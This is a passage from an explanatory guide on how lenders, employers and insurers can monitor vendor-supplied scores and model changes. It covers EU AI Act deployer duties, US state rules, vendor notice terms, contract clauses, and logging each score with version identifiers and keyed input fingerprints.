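The buyer can have to suspend use even if it has no proof of a fault and no idea of the cause. But "risk" here means only a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. A silent change that marked down women's job applications would very likely qualify, because it threatens the right to non-discrimination. A date error that took 25 points off the scores of a scattered group of borrowers is a harder case. No authority has had to decide such a case under Article 26,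 because the duty does not yet apply.

Article 26 treats banks and other regulated financial firms as meeting their "monitoring obligation" if they follow the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This wording refers only to monitoring, so the safer reading is that a bank must still suspend a risky score and report it.

Buyers must keep for at least six months any logs that the system automatically generates and that are under their control. If a hosted service stores its logs on the vendor's computers, the buyer may have very little to keep. Six months would have been long enough for lenders to look back when they heard about the Equifax fault after nine weeks, but it is too short for a comparison with last year's scores.

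Buyers must tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. An accompanying recital, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces, says buyers should also tell them about their right to an explanation. This is less demanding than the American letter, which must contain the reasons or an offer to provide them.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, mainly because technical standards were late. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Cooley advises companies to keep preparing. Other EU law applies in the meantime, including the data protection rules on fully automated decisions.

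Even after December 2027, the duties will not cover every bought score. The Act applies to a system already on the market before that date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender could therefore use an old score for years without any duties under Article 26. If the vendor then redesigned the score significantly without telling the lender, the lender would have a duty to monitor it but would not know.

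### Insurance, hiring and health care

American rules outside banking vary by state and city. The three below are all in force, and each answers the four questions differently.

| | Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 (insurance) | New York City Local Law 144 (hiring) | California Senate Bill 1120 (health care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Life insurers since 2023, car and health insurers since October 2025 | Employers using automated hiring tools, enforced since July 2023 | Health plans deciding whether care is medically necessary, since January 2025 |
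| Monitor? | Yes, with allowance for model drift | A bias audit every year | Periodic review of performance and outcomes |
| Keep records? | An inventory of models with version control | A public summary of the latest audit | The tool must be open to inspection |
| Stop? | No automatic halt, but the insurer must document how it addresses unfair discrimination | Yes, if the last audit is more than a year old | The tool may never deny care by itself; a clinician must decide |
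| Explain? | A process for answering consumers' questions and complaints | Notice before use, but no reasons for rejection | Written reasons for a denial |

Colorado's rule best addresses unannounced changes, since it covers both drift and model versions. New York's rule is the most concrete, but it depends on the model staying the same between audits.

The New York audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the sample median, then divides each share by the largest one. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 270 men and 230 women score above the median. The shares are 54% and 46%, so the ratio for women is 0.46 / 0.54, or about 0.85. The city's law requires the employer to publish this ratio but sets no minimum.

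If the audit takes place in January and the vendor replaces the model in March, the published ratio describes a model that no longer scores anyone. The city could argue that the replacement is a new tool and needs its own audit before use. But an employer that does not know about the replacement will keep relying on the old audit until the following January. The old result may still roughly indicate the new model's preferences, though in Facchini's tests the size of those preferences often differed between a model and its successor.

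More frequent audits would detect only some changes. If the new model scores every candidate five points lower, the median falls by five points and the ratio stays at 0.85. Yet an employer with a cut-off of 60 now rejects everyone who would previously have scored between 60 and 64. The audit cannot detect this change because it measures differences between groups, while the employer's decisions depend on the scores themselves.

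## Choosing the vendor and writing the contract

A buyer that must monitor a score, explain it and correct its mistakes needs the vendor's cooperation, and has the most leverage to get it before signing. Standard terms offer very little cooperation. The best evidence on these terms concerns companies that run large language models, and a credit bureau's contract may look quite different. But the evidence also matters to an employer that has never dealt with a model company, because the firm that sells it a CV screener may rent the underlying model on standard terms. That firm can then hardly promise the employer more than the model company promises the firm.

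### What model companies promise

In October 2026, Facchini coded 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and terms of six firms. The notice the firms say they will give before retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months. The table covers five of the firms. Together AI hosts other companies' models.

| Firm | Stated notice | What happened to a model in the audit |
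|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | gpt-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | mistral-large-2411: 3 months |
| Google | None | gemini-2.0-flash: 3.5 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | claude-fable-5-1: still active |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days before redirecting a name | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is known |

In the only two cases where Facchini could compare stated notice with actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave half of what they had stated. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Google, which had promised no notice period, gave slightly more notice than either.

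A customer would struggle to enforce any of these periods, because they appear in documentation that the vendor can edit at any time. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or notice of changes, and every contract lets the vendor change or discontinue the service. Google may discontinue any API (the connection through which a customer's software calls the model) without liability. OpenAI's customers can terminate if the company materially reduces what the service does, but this right does not let them keep the model they tested. Facchini coded the documents alone, with a language model's help. All of them were public, so they would not show better terms that large customers may have negotiated.

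Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, has 29 questions about what a company discloses after it releases a model. The nine companies they scored earned 44% of the points on average. All nine provide versioned identifiers, so a buyer can usually request something more specific than a product name. Only two publish a full list of which version each alias points to, and none lets an outsider check which model it is serving.

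Six of the nine vendors have terms that may discourage independent testing. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and a vendor could stretch that restriction to cover tests. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause of this kind, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports. A bank that tests the credit scores it uses is not building a competing model, so these five vendors' clauses probably don't prohibit its tests, but Cohere's could well do so.

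Openness and freedom to test do not go together. Cohere earned the highest percentage on the scorecard, while Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, whose terms do not restrict testing, all scored below 41%. A buyer therefore has to decide which it needs more. For a bought score, permission to test is probably more useful than good documentation, because testing can reveal changes the vendor never documents.

The buyer should also compare the notice period with the time it needs to approve a new version. Suppose an employer needs four weeks to test a new screener, another four for an outside bias audit and two for internal approval. Anthropic's 60 days' notice would fall about ten days short. OpenAI's six months would be more than enough, and the three months it gave in practice would leave about three weeks to spare.

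### Published clauses to start from

A buyer can borrow some contract wording from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. GSA issued a clause for language model contracts on 28 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October, and formal rulemaking will follow. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it covers a purchase only if the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying. GSA had published two earlier drafts, in March and June, and some of the wording it later dropped or softened suits a private buyer well.

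The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document, not an official position. The Commission also offers a light version for AI that is not high-risk and a commentary on how to adapt the clauses (*Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*). The clauses are written for public bodies, but Van Bael & Bellis's *European Commission Publishes Updated Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement* (2025) recommends them to private buyers too.

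Neither text exactly fits a score bought from a vendor. GSA was mainly concerned with protecting government data, and the Commission with matching the AI Act, so a lender or employer will need to add to both.

### Identifying the version and defining a change

The contract should require the vendor to return a version identifier with every score. Otherwise the buyer cannot tell which decisions it made before a change and which it made after. When Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash, for example, the responses did not show the switch, so a customer could not have used them to identify which of its past scores came before the switch and which came after.

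The identifier should cover everything that can alter a score, because an identifier for the model alone would have stayed the same throughout the Equifax fault. It would work like the new build number that a software company gives each release. Replicate, another hosting firm, comes close by labeling each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the deployed files, so changing the files changes the code. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company in their sample that offers this.

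A build number shows only that something changed, so it doesn't expose trade secrets, as a vendor may object that detailed identifiers do. The buyer can also accept the protection that vendors won in GSA's June draft, which expressly exempted them from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The more serious weakness is that the buyer has to trust the vendor to update the number, and a vendor that releases test code by accident may well forget to.

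The definition of "change" largely determines how much protection the rest of the contract gives. A definition that covers only the model would miss cases like Anthropic's redeployment of Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, which added a new safety filter but left the weights unchanged. If the definition covers only "material" changes, the vendor decides which changes are material. The Commission's clauses define a "Substantial Modification" as a change that the supplier did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A vendor that had planned to retrain its model every quarter could therefore move every score by ten points without making a substantial modification.

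Abraham and Bucknall suggest requiring companies to disclose any change to certain components, including standing instructions, filters, routing and the software that splits text into tokens. They also suggest requiring companies to update documentation when a system's answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold. They propose these rules for regulators, but a buyer can put the same two requirements in a contract. For a conventional score, the list of components should include the code that computes attributes and the data sources.

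Vendors can fairly object to giving notice of every small repair, because they change their systems constantly and the notices would overwhelm the buyer. The objection is less convincing for infrastructure changes. According to OpenAI's documentation, infrastructure changes that can alter a model's output happen only a few times a year.

A reasonable compromise is for the vendor to score an agreed set of cases before and after each release, and to notify the buyer only if a score changes. This also catches changes the vendor did not expect to matter. Equifax's fault altered about 12% of mortgage scores from the affected server, so comparing even a hundred randomly chosen files would very probably have revealed it at some point during those three weeks. The vendor should repeat the comparison for several weeks after a release, because an error such as a frozen date may do little harm on the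 first day.

### Notice and a period with both versions

Advance notice gives the buyer time to test a new version before it affects anyone. GSA's final clause requires 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as replacing the language model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

Firms that build on other companies' models object strongly to this. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written on behalf of federal contractors, argues that contractors have no leverage to make a model company give advance notice, and often do not know that a model has changed unless the company publishes release notes. The Coalition wanted GSA to require only reasonable efforts.

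The objection is honest, but it should worry a buyer, because a vendor that would not notice a change in its own underlying model cannot be monitoring its scores very closely. The buyer should ask which model the vendor uses, who hosts it, whether the vendor has pinned the version, and what tests the vendor runs itself.

GSA partly accommodated the contractors. When a model company retires a model, the contractor has five business days after the company's notice to tell the government. If the company gives 60 days' notice, the buyer still gets more than seven weeks. But Together AI gives only three days' notice of a redirect. If a redirect counts as a retirement, the contractor could meet its deadline and still tell the buyer after the new model had taken over. A buyer should require the vendor to pass on such notices within one business day, and should avoid vendors whose suppliers promise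 only a few days' notice.

Notice is much more useful if the buyer can use both versions for a while. In its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide access to both models for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. According to Legal 500, the final clause requires best efforts to provide the successor when a third party retires a model. Access to the successor does not guarantee an overlap, so a private buyer may prefer the March wording.

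Thirty days is plenty for the lender in the running example. It would collect two scores for each of 30,000 applicants, and a change that affected 3% of them would show up in about 900 cases. An employer with 200 applicants a month would see only six such cases, so it should ask for the right to run stored CVs through both versions as well as new ones. Neither buyer would learn within a month whether the new score predicts repayment or job performance better than the old one.

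The vendor's main objection will be the cost of running two systems, so the parties could agree on a fixed number of free second scores. If the vendor rents its model, it may be unable to keep the old one running, although another host sometimes can. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service. But hosts may use different filters or run a model at lower numerical precision, so the buyer should treat a move between hosts as a change and test it.

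### Permission to test

If the contract bans benchmarking, the buyer could breach it by checking whether its own decisions are still sound. The buyer therefore needs explicit permission to re-score a fixed test set.

A contract can also borrow wording from the March draft, in which the GSA reserved the right to run its own automated benchmarks at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users" and required contractors to provide the tools for this. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final clause kept the right to run automated assessments. Testing the live system is essential because tests on a separate demonstration system could easily have missed Equifax's fault.

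Vendors worry that a buyer will use tests to copy the model or publish unflattering comparisons. The buyer can agree to use the results only internally, except for sharing them with its auditors and regulators, and accept a monthly limit on test requests. It should resist any requirement to mark test requests or share test cases in advance, since the vendor could then treat them differently from real applicants. The March draft classed the government's benchmarks as government data and did not require the government to reveal them.

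A credit bureau holds the files, and they keep changing, so permission is not enough. The contract would have to require the bureau to keep a set of frozen files, score them through its live system and report the results. The bureau may object to the work, but one set of files could serve all its customers.

### Faults and the people they affect

A duty to report faults quickly would prevent a delay like Equifax's, which lasted about nine weeks, if the deadline starts at the right moment. According to FedScoop, GSA's final clause gives contractors seven days to report a change that materially degrades performance or increases bias, and 72 hours after "actual knowledge" to report a material violation. Under the "actual knowledge" standard, a vendor could investigate for weeks before admitting that it knew of a violation.

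The buyer should ask the vendor to give notice when it starts to investigate possible wrong scores. Equifax began investigating on 22 March 2022, so if its contracts had required notice within 72 hours, it would have had to tell lenders by 25 March, two weeks before the final repair. In the running example, where a fault wrongly refuses ten people a day, a lender that stopped using the score on 25 March would have avoided about 140 wrong refusals.

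Vendors can reasonably object that most investigations come to nothing and that early warnings would cause needless halts. In its comments on the June draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement made a similar complaint about having to report every known breach, however trivial, and GSA narrowed the duty to material violations. An early notice can be brief and confidential, stating only which scores may be wrong and since when. The buyer can then decide whether the risk justifies a halt. The contract should also define faults to include incorrect scores and reasons, because GSA's separate incident rule concerns security and might not cover an ordinary coding error.

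After a fault, the buyer needs a list of every affected transaction with the original and corrected scores and the corrected reasons. The vendor can produce this only if it has kept the inputs and can run a correct version of the scoring system on them. GSA requires contractors to preserve logs for 90 days after a security incident. If Equifax had kept its records for 90 days from the start of its fault, it would have had less than four weeks left when lenders learned of the fault.

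The European Commission's clauses favor the buyer more. The supplier must keep the logs it controls for the whole contract and hand them over at the end. An optional clause requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions, if necessary by providing source code and data sets. Many vendors would refuse to provide source code, and most buyers could do little with it anyway. A corrected score matters more to someone who was refused a loan. The vendor may have a better objection to keeping logs for longer, because this leaves more personal data for someone to steal. The parties can limit access to the logs and match the retention period to the buyer's legal duties.

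Correcting wrong decisions also costs money. Suppose the lender in the running example pays $2 per score, or $730,000 a year, and a three-week fault affects 630 people. The lender spends $100 reviewing each case and pays $500 to each of the 210 people it wrongly refused, which brings the total to $168,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at 25% of a year's fees, the lender can recover all of this. If the cap is 25% of the fees for the three affected weeks, it can recover only $10,500.

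The 25% figure comes from GSA's final clause, which applies it to the value of the affected order and to the cost of decommissioning a system after termination for cause. The clause does not cover correcting past decisions, so a lender or employer would have to add that. Vendors have reason to insist on some cap, because a single fault can affect every customer at once and the combined claims may far exceed what a vendor earns from scores that cost a few dollars each. A buyer may have more success asking for free correction work, with a higher cap for faults that the vendor reported late.

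### Leaving the vendor

A buyer should be able to halt a score at any time without paying for unused volume. Otherwise, a minimum monthly fee gives the buyer a reason to keep using a score it distrusts. GSA's June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with the problem. FedScoop reports that the final clause lets the government suspend use at any time. The final wording is better for buyers because they don't have to prove there is a problem.

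The contract should also let the buyer export its requests, scores, reasons and version identifiers in a standard format. The Coalition objected to supporting exports for free and feared that contractors would have to reveal how their databases work. A buyer can ask for only its own records. It should export them before the contract ends, because vendors often have to delete customer data then. GSA requires vendors to delete even backups unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. A lender that copied this clause without an exception might destroy records it has to keep for 25 months.

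No contract can guarantee that the service will stay available. Anthropic's Fable line, for example, was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. A buyer therefore needs a fallback it can start the same day.

### Illustrative wording

The following version and notice clauses are illustrative, and a lawyer would need to adapt them.

> *Version.* The Vendor shall return with every score an identifier for the exact combination of model, attribute code, instructions, filters and settings that produced it. The Vendor shall issue a new identifier whenever any of these changes and shall not reuse an old one. *Change.* "Change" means any alteration to these components, the Vendor's data sources or the infrastructure that runs the service, if it alters the score or reasons for any case in the Agreed Test Set or if the Vendor has not tested it on that set. *Notice.* The Vendor shall give the Buyer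 30 days' written notice of a Change, stating its date, the new identifier and the differences in scores on the Agreed Test Set. During this period the Buyer may use both versions. If an urgent repair or a supplier's decision makes 30 days impossible, the Vendor shall notify the Buyer within one business day of learning that the Change is necessary, and before making it if possible. *Faults.* The Vendor shall notify the Buyer within 72 hours of starting to investigate whether it has returned incorrect scores or reasons, even if it does not yet know the cause.

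Because untested alterations count as changes, the vendor has a strong incentive to test every release. For a language model, the parties must also agree on how much random variation to tolerate. They could have the vendor score each case 20 times and treat a release as a change only if the average score moves by more than an agreed number of points.

### When the buyer cannot negotiate

A credit union or a company with 50 employees will usually have to accept standard terms. It should still ask whether an order form can include one extra promise. The version identifier is a good choice because the vendor can provide it with little effort. Together AI's terms offer no guarantee of stability "absent an order form", which suggests that a guarantee is at least open to discussion. A vendor that sells to the US government under GSA's clause needs a procedure for sending notices, so adding another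 customer to the list should take little work.

Small buyers could negotiate together. The Coalition suggested that GSA agree on terms with the main model companies and publish a list of those it had accepted, so contractors would not each have to negotiate alone. A trade association could do the same for its members. A buyer on its own can at least save a dated copy of the vendor's documentation when it signs.

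Another option is to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. As Facchini notes, an organisation that hosts such a model itself controls when it changes, so an audit remains valid until the organisation changes the system. An employer could use one to rate CVs, but it would also have to freeze the surrounding software and have someone who could maintain the system and fix its security problems. It would have to validate the model itself, with no vendor to help or to hold responsible. Renting a deployment from a host that identifies versions by hash, as Replicate does, takes less work but leaves the buyer dependent on the host. Self-hosting helps a lender much less, because the lender's score depends on files that only the bureau has.

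A second vendor gives the buyer a fallback and a comparison. The lender could buy a second score for 50 of its 1,000 daily applicants and investigate if the usual gap between the two scores shifted. The comparison is of limited use if both vendors rely on the same bureau's data or the same language model, because a fault there could move both scores together. The buyer should work out a separate cut-off for the second score before it needs the fallback.

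The cheapest protection is often to decide fewer applications by score alone. In the running example, the lender receives scores from 635 to 659 for the ten people it wrongly refuses each day. If it sent everyone in that range to a loan officer instead of refusing them automatically, a person would review all ten. Suppose 50 applicants a day normally fall in this range. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take about 12 hours of staff time a day, and less at a small lender with fewer applications. This works only if the officer looks at other evidence, such as income and bank statements, rather than simply deferring to the score. A larger fault would still cause automatic refusals by pushing some scores below 635.

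## Recording every score by vendor, input and version

Suppose a lender's table records only applicants, dates and scores, and in March the average score falls from 690 to 684. The cause could be the vendor, the applicants or the lender's own software, but the table doesn't show which. The lender can tell these causes apart only if, when it received each score, it also recorded the input it had sent and the model version that produced the score.

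For the version part of this record, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose that firms whose trading and fraud detection systems depend on outside models log the vendor's model identifier and version "for every production inference", meaning each time the model produces a live result. A firm could then trace a sudden jump to a vendor's update instead of blaming it on new fraud patterns or market changes. The proposal is a design argument, and their numerical examples of drift are simulated.

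Recording the version alone is not enough. The elite premium of claude-fable-5-1 grew between two runs, even though every response Facchini received in both carried the same model name. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts only because the project had kept them.

### What each record should contain

The buyer should write one record for every score as it arrives. The examples below come from an invented employer that uses a language model to rate CVs.

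| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor and endpoint | The firm, the product and the server address that received the request | Firm X, CV screener, EU server |
| Version requested | The exact name in the buyer's request | screener-4 |
| Version served | The identifier in the vendor's response, or "missing" | screener-4.1 |
| Input fingerprint | A code computed from what the buyer sent | 7f3a |
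| Prompt and settings | The version of the instructions, and the value of every setting | Prompt 7, temperature 0 |
| Raw score and reason codes | The vendor's complete response, before any rounding | 64, "limited experience" |
| Time | When the vendor computed the score, and when the buyer used it | 2 March, 10:14 and 10:15 |
| Cut-off version | The decision rule in force | Rule 12 (60 points) |
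| Decision | The outcome, and whether a person decided | Interview, automatic |

The requested and served versions need separate fields because an alias can point to different models on different days. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already separates them. But its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* recommends but does not require the field for the model that responded, so a buyer should expect gaps. The server address is also worth keeping. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, many hosting firms accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a buyer's software may list OpenAI as the provider when another company ran the model.

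When a vendor's response doesn't include a version, the buyer should record the version as "missing". Suppose a vendor's responses include version "4.1" until 10 March and no version after that. If the buyer's software fills the gap with the last known version, the log will show 4.1 throughout, even though something may have changed on that date. Leaving the field blank is also risky. Most databases treat a comparison with a blank as neither true nor false, so a search for records whose version differs from 4.1 will skip the blank ones. The buyer should investigate if the share of missing values jumps, and should not assume that two records marked "missing" have the same version.

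A different value, such as "not stored", should cover cases where the buyer's own software failed to keep the version, as in Facchini's first audit. Invoices can partly fill that gap, but they can't show which version scored a particular applicant. For three of the four models in that audit, the providers' billing records matched Facchini's count of input tokens to within a few percent.

Even a complete version field contains only what the vendor reports. Google's redirect of gemini-3.7-flash never showed in the responses, so the buyer should keep a dated list of vendors' announcements next to the log. The buyer should not edit old records to match the announcements, because the records would then no longer show what the buyer knew when it made each decision.

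**Prompt and settings.** A buyer that changes its own prompt can easily mistake the effect for a change at the vendor. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a system at the retailer Target in which a language model rates product recommendations from 1 to 10 and raises an alert about bad ones. They rewrote the prompt without changing the model, partly to make the answers easier for software to read. On a benchmark of about 420 recommendations, the share that raised an alert fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. The chance that the model rated a bad recommendation below a good one fell from 87% to 83%, which could be partly luck. With GPT-5, the new prompt reduced the same measure from 84% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A log that recorded the model name but not the prompt would not show why performance had dropped.

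The settings field should record actual values, not just "default", when the buyer can find them, because defaults can differ between versions or hosting platforms. The available settings also vary. Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 where the provider allowed it, but claude-fable-5-1 does not accept a temperature setting.

**Raw responses.** The buyer should keep responses that its software could not read, since the failures may not be random. Of Facchini's 248,400 responses, 251 did not follow the required format. In one model's run, these failures clustered by founder and by hour, so discarding them would have mainly removed responses about founders with minority names or non-elite degrees. Facchini used a fixed rule to recover every decision and found that the failures made almost no difference to the results, which would have been impossible to check without the original text. If the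 software retries automatically after a failure, it should record each attempt separately.

Records of approvals matter as much as records of refusals, because a fault that raises scores shows up mostly among people the lender approved. Nesen and colleagues similarly log both the recommendations that pass and those that raise an alert.

**Cut-off and decision.** If a lender lowers its cut-off from 660 to 650 on 1 May, a score of 655 leads to a refusal in April and an approval in May, although the vendor has changed nothing. The cut-off version should identify the whole rule, including any range of middle scores that goes to a person.

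The record needs both the time a score was computed and the time it was used, because a lender may reuse a recent score when someone applies again, to save the fee. A cached score can hide a change at the vendor, because it comes from the old version. It can also prolong the effects of a fault. Equifax fully repaired its server on 8 April 2022, but a lender that reused scores for up to 30 days could still have refused someone on 7 May because of a wrong score from 7 April.

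Caching can hide a vendor's changes from the buyer's tests. If the buyer submits the same CV every week and a cache returns the stored score, the score will stay the same whatever the vendor changes. The cache could be in the buyer's own system, at a reseller or at the vendor, so the buyer should find out how to bypass it in each place. An unusually fast reply may mean that the score came from a cache.

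### Fingerprinting an input

A fingerprint lets the buyer check whether two inputs were the same without reading either one. Suppose one branch of a lender sends an applicant's monthly income as "$4,200.00", followed by her date of birth as "April 3, 1988". Another branch sends the date first, as "04/03/88", and then the income as "4200". Both requests contain the same facts, but they would not match in a simple comparison.

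The lender therefore starts by writing the facts in a standard form, with fixed names, order and units:

`birth_date=1988-04-03;income_usd_month=4200;zip=60614`

The names and separators prevent two different inputs from producing the same string. The lender marks empty fields explicitly. It leaves out anything that changes with every request but doesn't affect the score, such as a request number, because otherwise no two fingerprints would match.

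It then applies a keyed hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short code with the help of a secret key:

$$F = H_k(c(x))$$

Here *x* is the input, *c* the conversion to standard form, *k* the key, *H* the hash (commonly HMAC) and *F* the fingerprint. The same input and key always give the same fingerprint. Changing one digit of the income gives an unrelated fingerprint, so fingerprints show whether two inputs match but not how close they are. The lender should also record which key and formatting rules it used, since changing either changes every fingerprint.

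For a language model, standard form can hide differences in wording and layout that affect the score. The employer should fingerprint the exact text it sends, including any instructions it adds. If it also extracts facts into fields, it can fingerprint those fields separately. When the facts match but the text differs, the employer's own software has probably changed.

### Why the hash needs a key

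Hashing personal data without a key gives little protection if someone can guess the data. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned in 2024 that hashing does not make data anonymous. For example, there are at most a billion nine-digit US Social Security numbers. Anyone with the log can hash every possible number and look for a match, which the FTC's staff say now takes seconds.

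An input with several fields is harder to guess, unless the guesser already knows most of them. Suppose a woman's former husband works at the lender and can read the log. He knows her date of birth and zip code. If he tries every monthly income up to $20,000 in steps of $10, he needs at most 2,000 hashes to find her record, which gives him her income and her score. If the lender uses a keyed hash and keeps the key where he can't get it, he can't compute hashes to compare with the log.

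The log is still subject to data protection law despite the key. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, explains in a summary of its guidance that when identifiers are replaced in this way, reconnecting the data to a person requires extra information, such as a lookup table or secret key. The lender has that information. In draft guidelines, the EDPB (2026) adds that data is plainly not anonymous if someone can easily reverse its pseudonyms.

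### Keeping a copy that the vendor can score again

The employer can't recover an input from its hash, so it can't use the hash to get a new score from the vendor or to see what changed when two hashes differ. It therefore also needs an encrypted copy of each input, which it stores apart from the log and links by record number.

The copy is most useful if the vendor still offers the recorded version. Aldridge and Krawciw want contracts to guarantee this, so that a firm can rerun the logged version of a vendor's decision system with one input changed and the others held fixed. In their simulated trading system, a monitor with this access detected drift after 7 periods, while one limited to past results took 55. A vendor can grant such access without revealing its model.

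### Comparing four records

The employer submits the same CV on three dates, and on the third date also submits a different CV. The vendor, endpoint, prompt and settings stay the same, and no score comes from a cache.

| Record | Date | Input fingerprint | Version served | Score | Decision at a cut-off of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 March | 7f3a | 4.1 | 64 | Interview |
| B | 9 March | 7f3a | 4.1 | 57 | Reject |
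| C | 16 March | 7f3a | 4.2 | 58 | Reject |
| D | 16 March | c09e | 4.2 | 71 | Interview |

Records A and B have the same input and version but different scores, which suggests either a silent change or randomness. If the vendor uses a conventional formula and the buyer supplies all the data, randomness normally can't explain the difference, so the buyer should ask the vendor about even a small one. If the vendor uses a language model, whether a difference is suspicious depends on how much the scores usually vary. Suppose repeated scores of one CV have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 4.2 ($3\sqrt{2}$), and a gap of 7 points or more would occur by chance in about one pair in ten. One such gap is therefore too little evidence to accuse the vendor of a silent change, and the employer should score the CV several more times.

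Records B and C have the same input but different versions, so the difference between their scores estimates the effect of the new version, here a rise of 1 point. Comparing C with A instead gives a fall of 6 points. An employer that skipped the 9 March test would have blamed version 4.2 for a drop that appeared before that version arrived. The best comparison runs both versions on the same day and takes several scores from each.

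Record D has a new input, so comparing its score directly with the others can't show whether the vendor changed the scoring. The second candidate may have a better CV. Scores from different applicants can still provide evidence of a change, but only through statistics on a large group.

If the vendor had returned no version with record C, the employer would know that the score had barely moved since B, but not whether the old or the new version had produced it. Even matching scores would not prove that nothing had changed. Most scores from Equifax's faulty server were correct, so a single case could easily have received the same score despite the fault.

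### When the vendor holds the data

These rules can mislead a lender that buys a bureau score. The lender's fingerprint covers only the data it sent, usually a name and address. When an applicant's bureau file changes and her score correctly changes as a result, the log will show a different score for the same input and version, which looks like a silent change. The lender should mark such records "vendor-held data" and not apply the rule to them.

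A log of fingerprints would not have distinguished the applicants affected by the Equifax fault from people whose files had really changed, because both would have looked the same.

More information from the vendor would narrow down the cause. The contract could require the bureau to return a keyed fingerprint of the file it used, a version identifier for its attribute code, the calculation date and the attributes. If the file and date match but an attribute differs, the attribute code probably caused the difference. The date matters because some attributes, such as the age of an account, correctly change over time even if the file does not.

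Logged attributes can also reveal a fault when no applicant has applied twice. If the bureau supplies both the oldest account's opening date and its age, the lender can calculate the age itself and compare the two. If the bureau's calculation used a frozen current date, its figure would be too low, and the gap would grow every day. This check works only for attributes that the lender can recalculate, so it would miss an error in the bureau's underlying records.

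### Storing the log and deleting from it

The log should be append-only, meaning that people can add records but not alter or remove them unnoticed. If the vendor later corrects a score, the buyer adds a new record that refers to the old one. The buyer keeps the old record because it will need the wrong score it acted on to find the people affected.

The buyer can detect tampering by keeping a separate ledger with a hash of each record, where each entry also includes a hash of the previous entry. Changing an old record then breaks the chain. An administrator with full access could rebuild the whole chain, so the buyer should send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day.

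This conflicts with the duty to delete personal data when the buyer no longer needs it. The closest official advice is in the EDPB's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). A blockchain is a shared append-only ledger. Part of the advice does not cover a ledger that one organization runs for itself, but the EDPB says its protective measures may be useful there too. It recommends keeping personal data off the ledger and storing only a hash made with a secret key or a long random number called a salt. Being unable to remove entries does not justify keeping personal data for as long as the ledger exists.

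A buyer can follow this by storing the full records, including scores and fingerprints, in an ordinary database from which it can delete them, and keeping only a salted hash of each record in the ledger. When the retention period for an applicant ends, the buyer has to delete her record, the copy of her input and the salt, along with any backups of them. The EDPB treats the hash as personal data until they are deleted. The ledger entry stays in the chain afterward, but nobody should be able to link it to her unless the salt has leaked or the hashing method has been broken.

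The law sets how long a buyer must keep some of these records, but the buyer may want to compare scores over longer periods. It could keep weekly counts of scores by version after deleting the individual records. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, data may count as anonymous if it contains no unique combination of details about one person, can't be linked to a person through other data and allows no meaningful inference about an individual. A table with thousands of applicants in broad score bands might meet these conditions, but a list of scores with exact times probably wouldn't, because the times alone could distinguish one applicant from another. The buyer can keep records of invented test applicants indefinitely, because they describe no real person.

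The records are cheap to store. At 1,000 applications a day, a lender accumulates about 760,000 records in 25 months, which take up about 1.5 gigabytes at 2 kilobytes each. Most of the cost comes from controlling access. Analysts who look for drift need versions, scores and fingerprints, but rarely names or full inputs. Only a few people should be able to open the stored inputs, and someone else should control the fingerprint key. The system should log each time anyone opens an input.

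The log can also help the buyer check what data it sends to the vendor. Aldridge and Krawciw want firms to list the data that must never go to a vendor, such as full card numbers, and to record with each request whether any of it was present. In their example, a system is supposed to send only a transaction number and a risk score, but a later software change makes it also send a memo containing a full account number. The buyer should run this check on the outgoing text, because the vendor's assurances about what it keeps don't show what the buyer's software sent.

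## Re-scoring fixed cases to detect a change at the vendor

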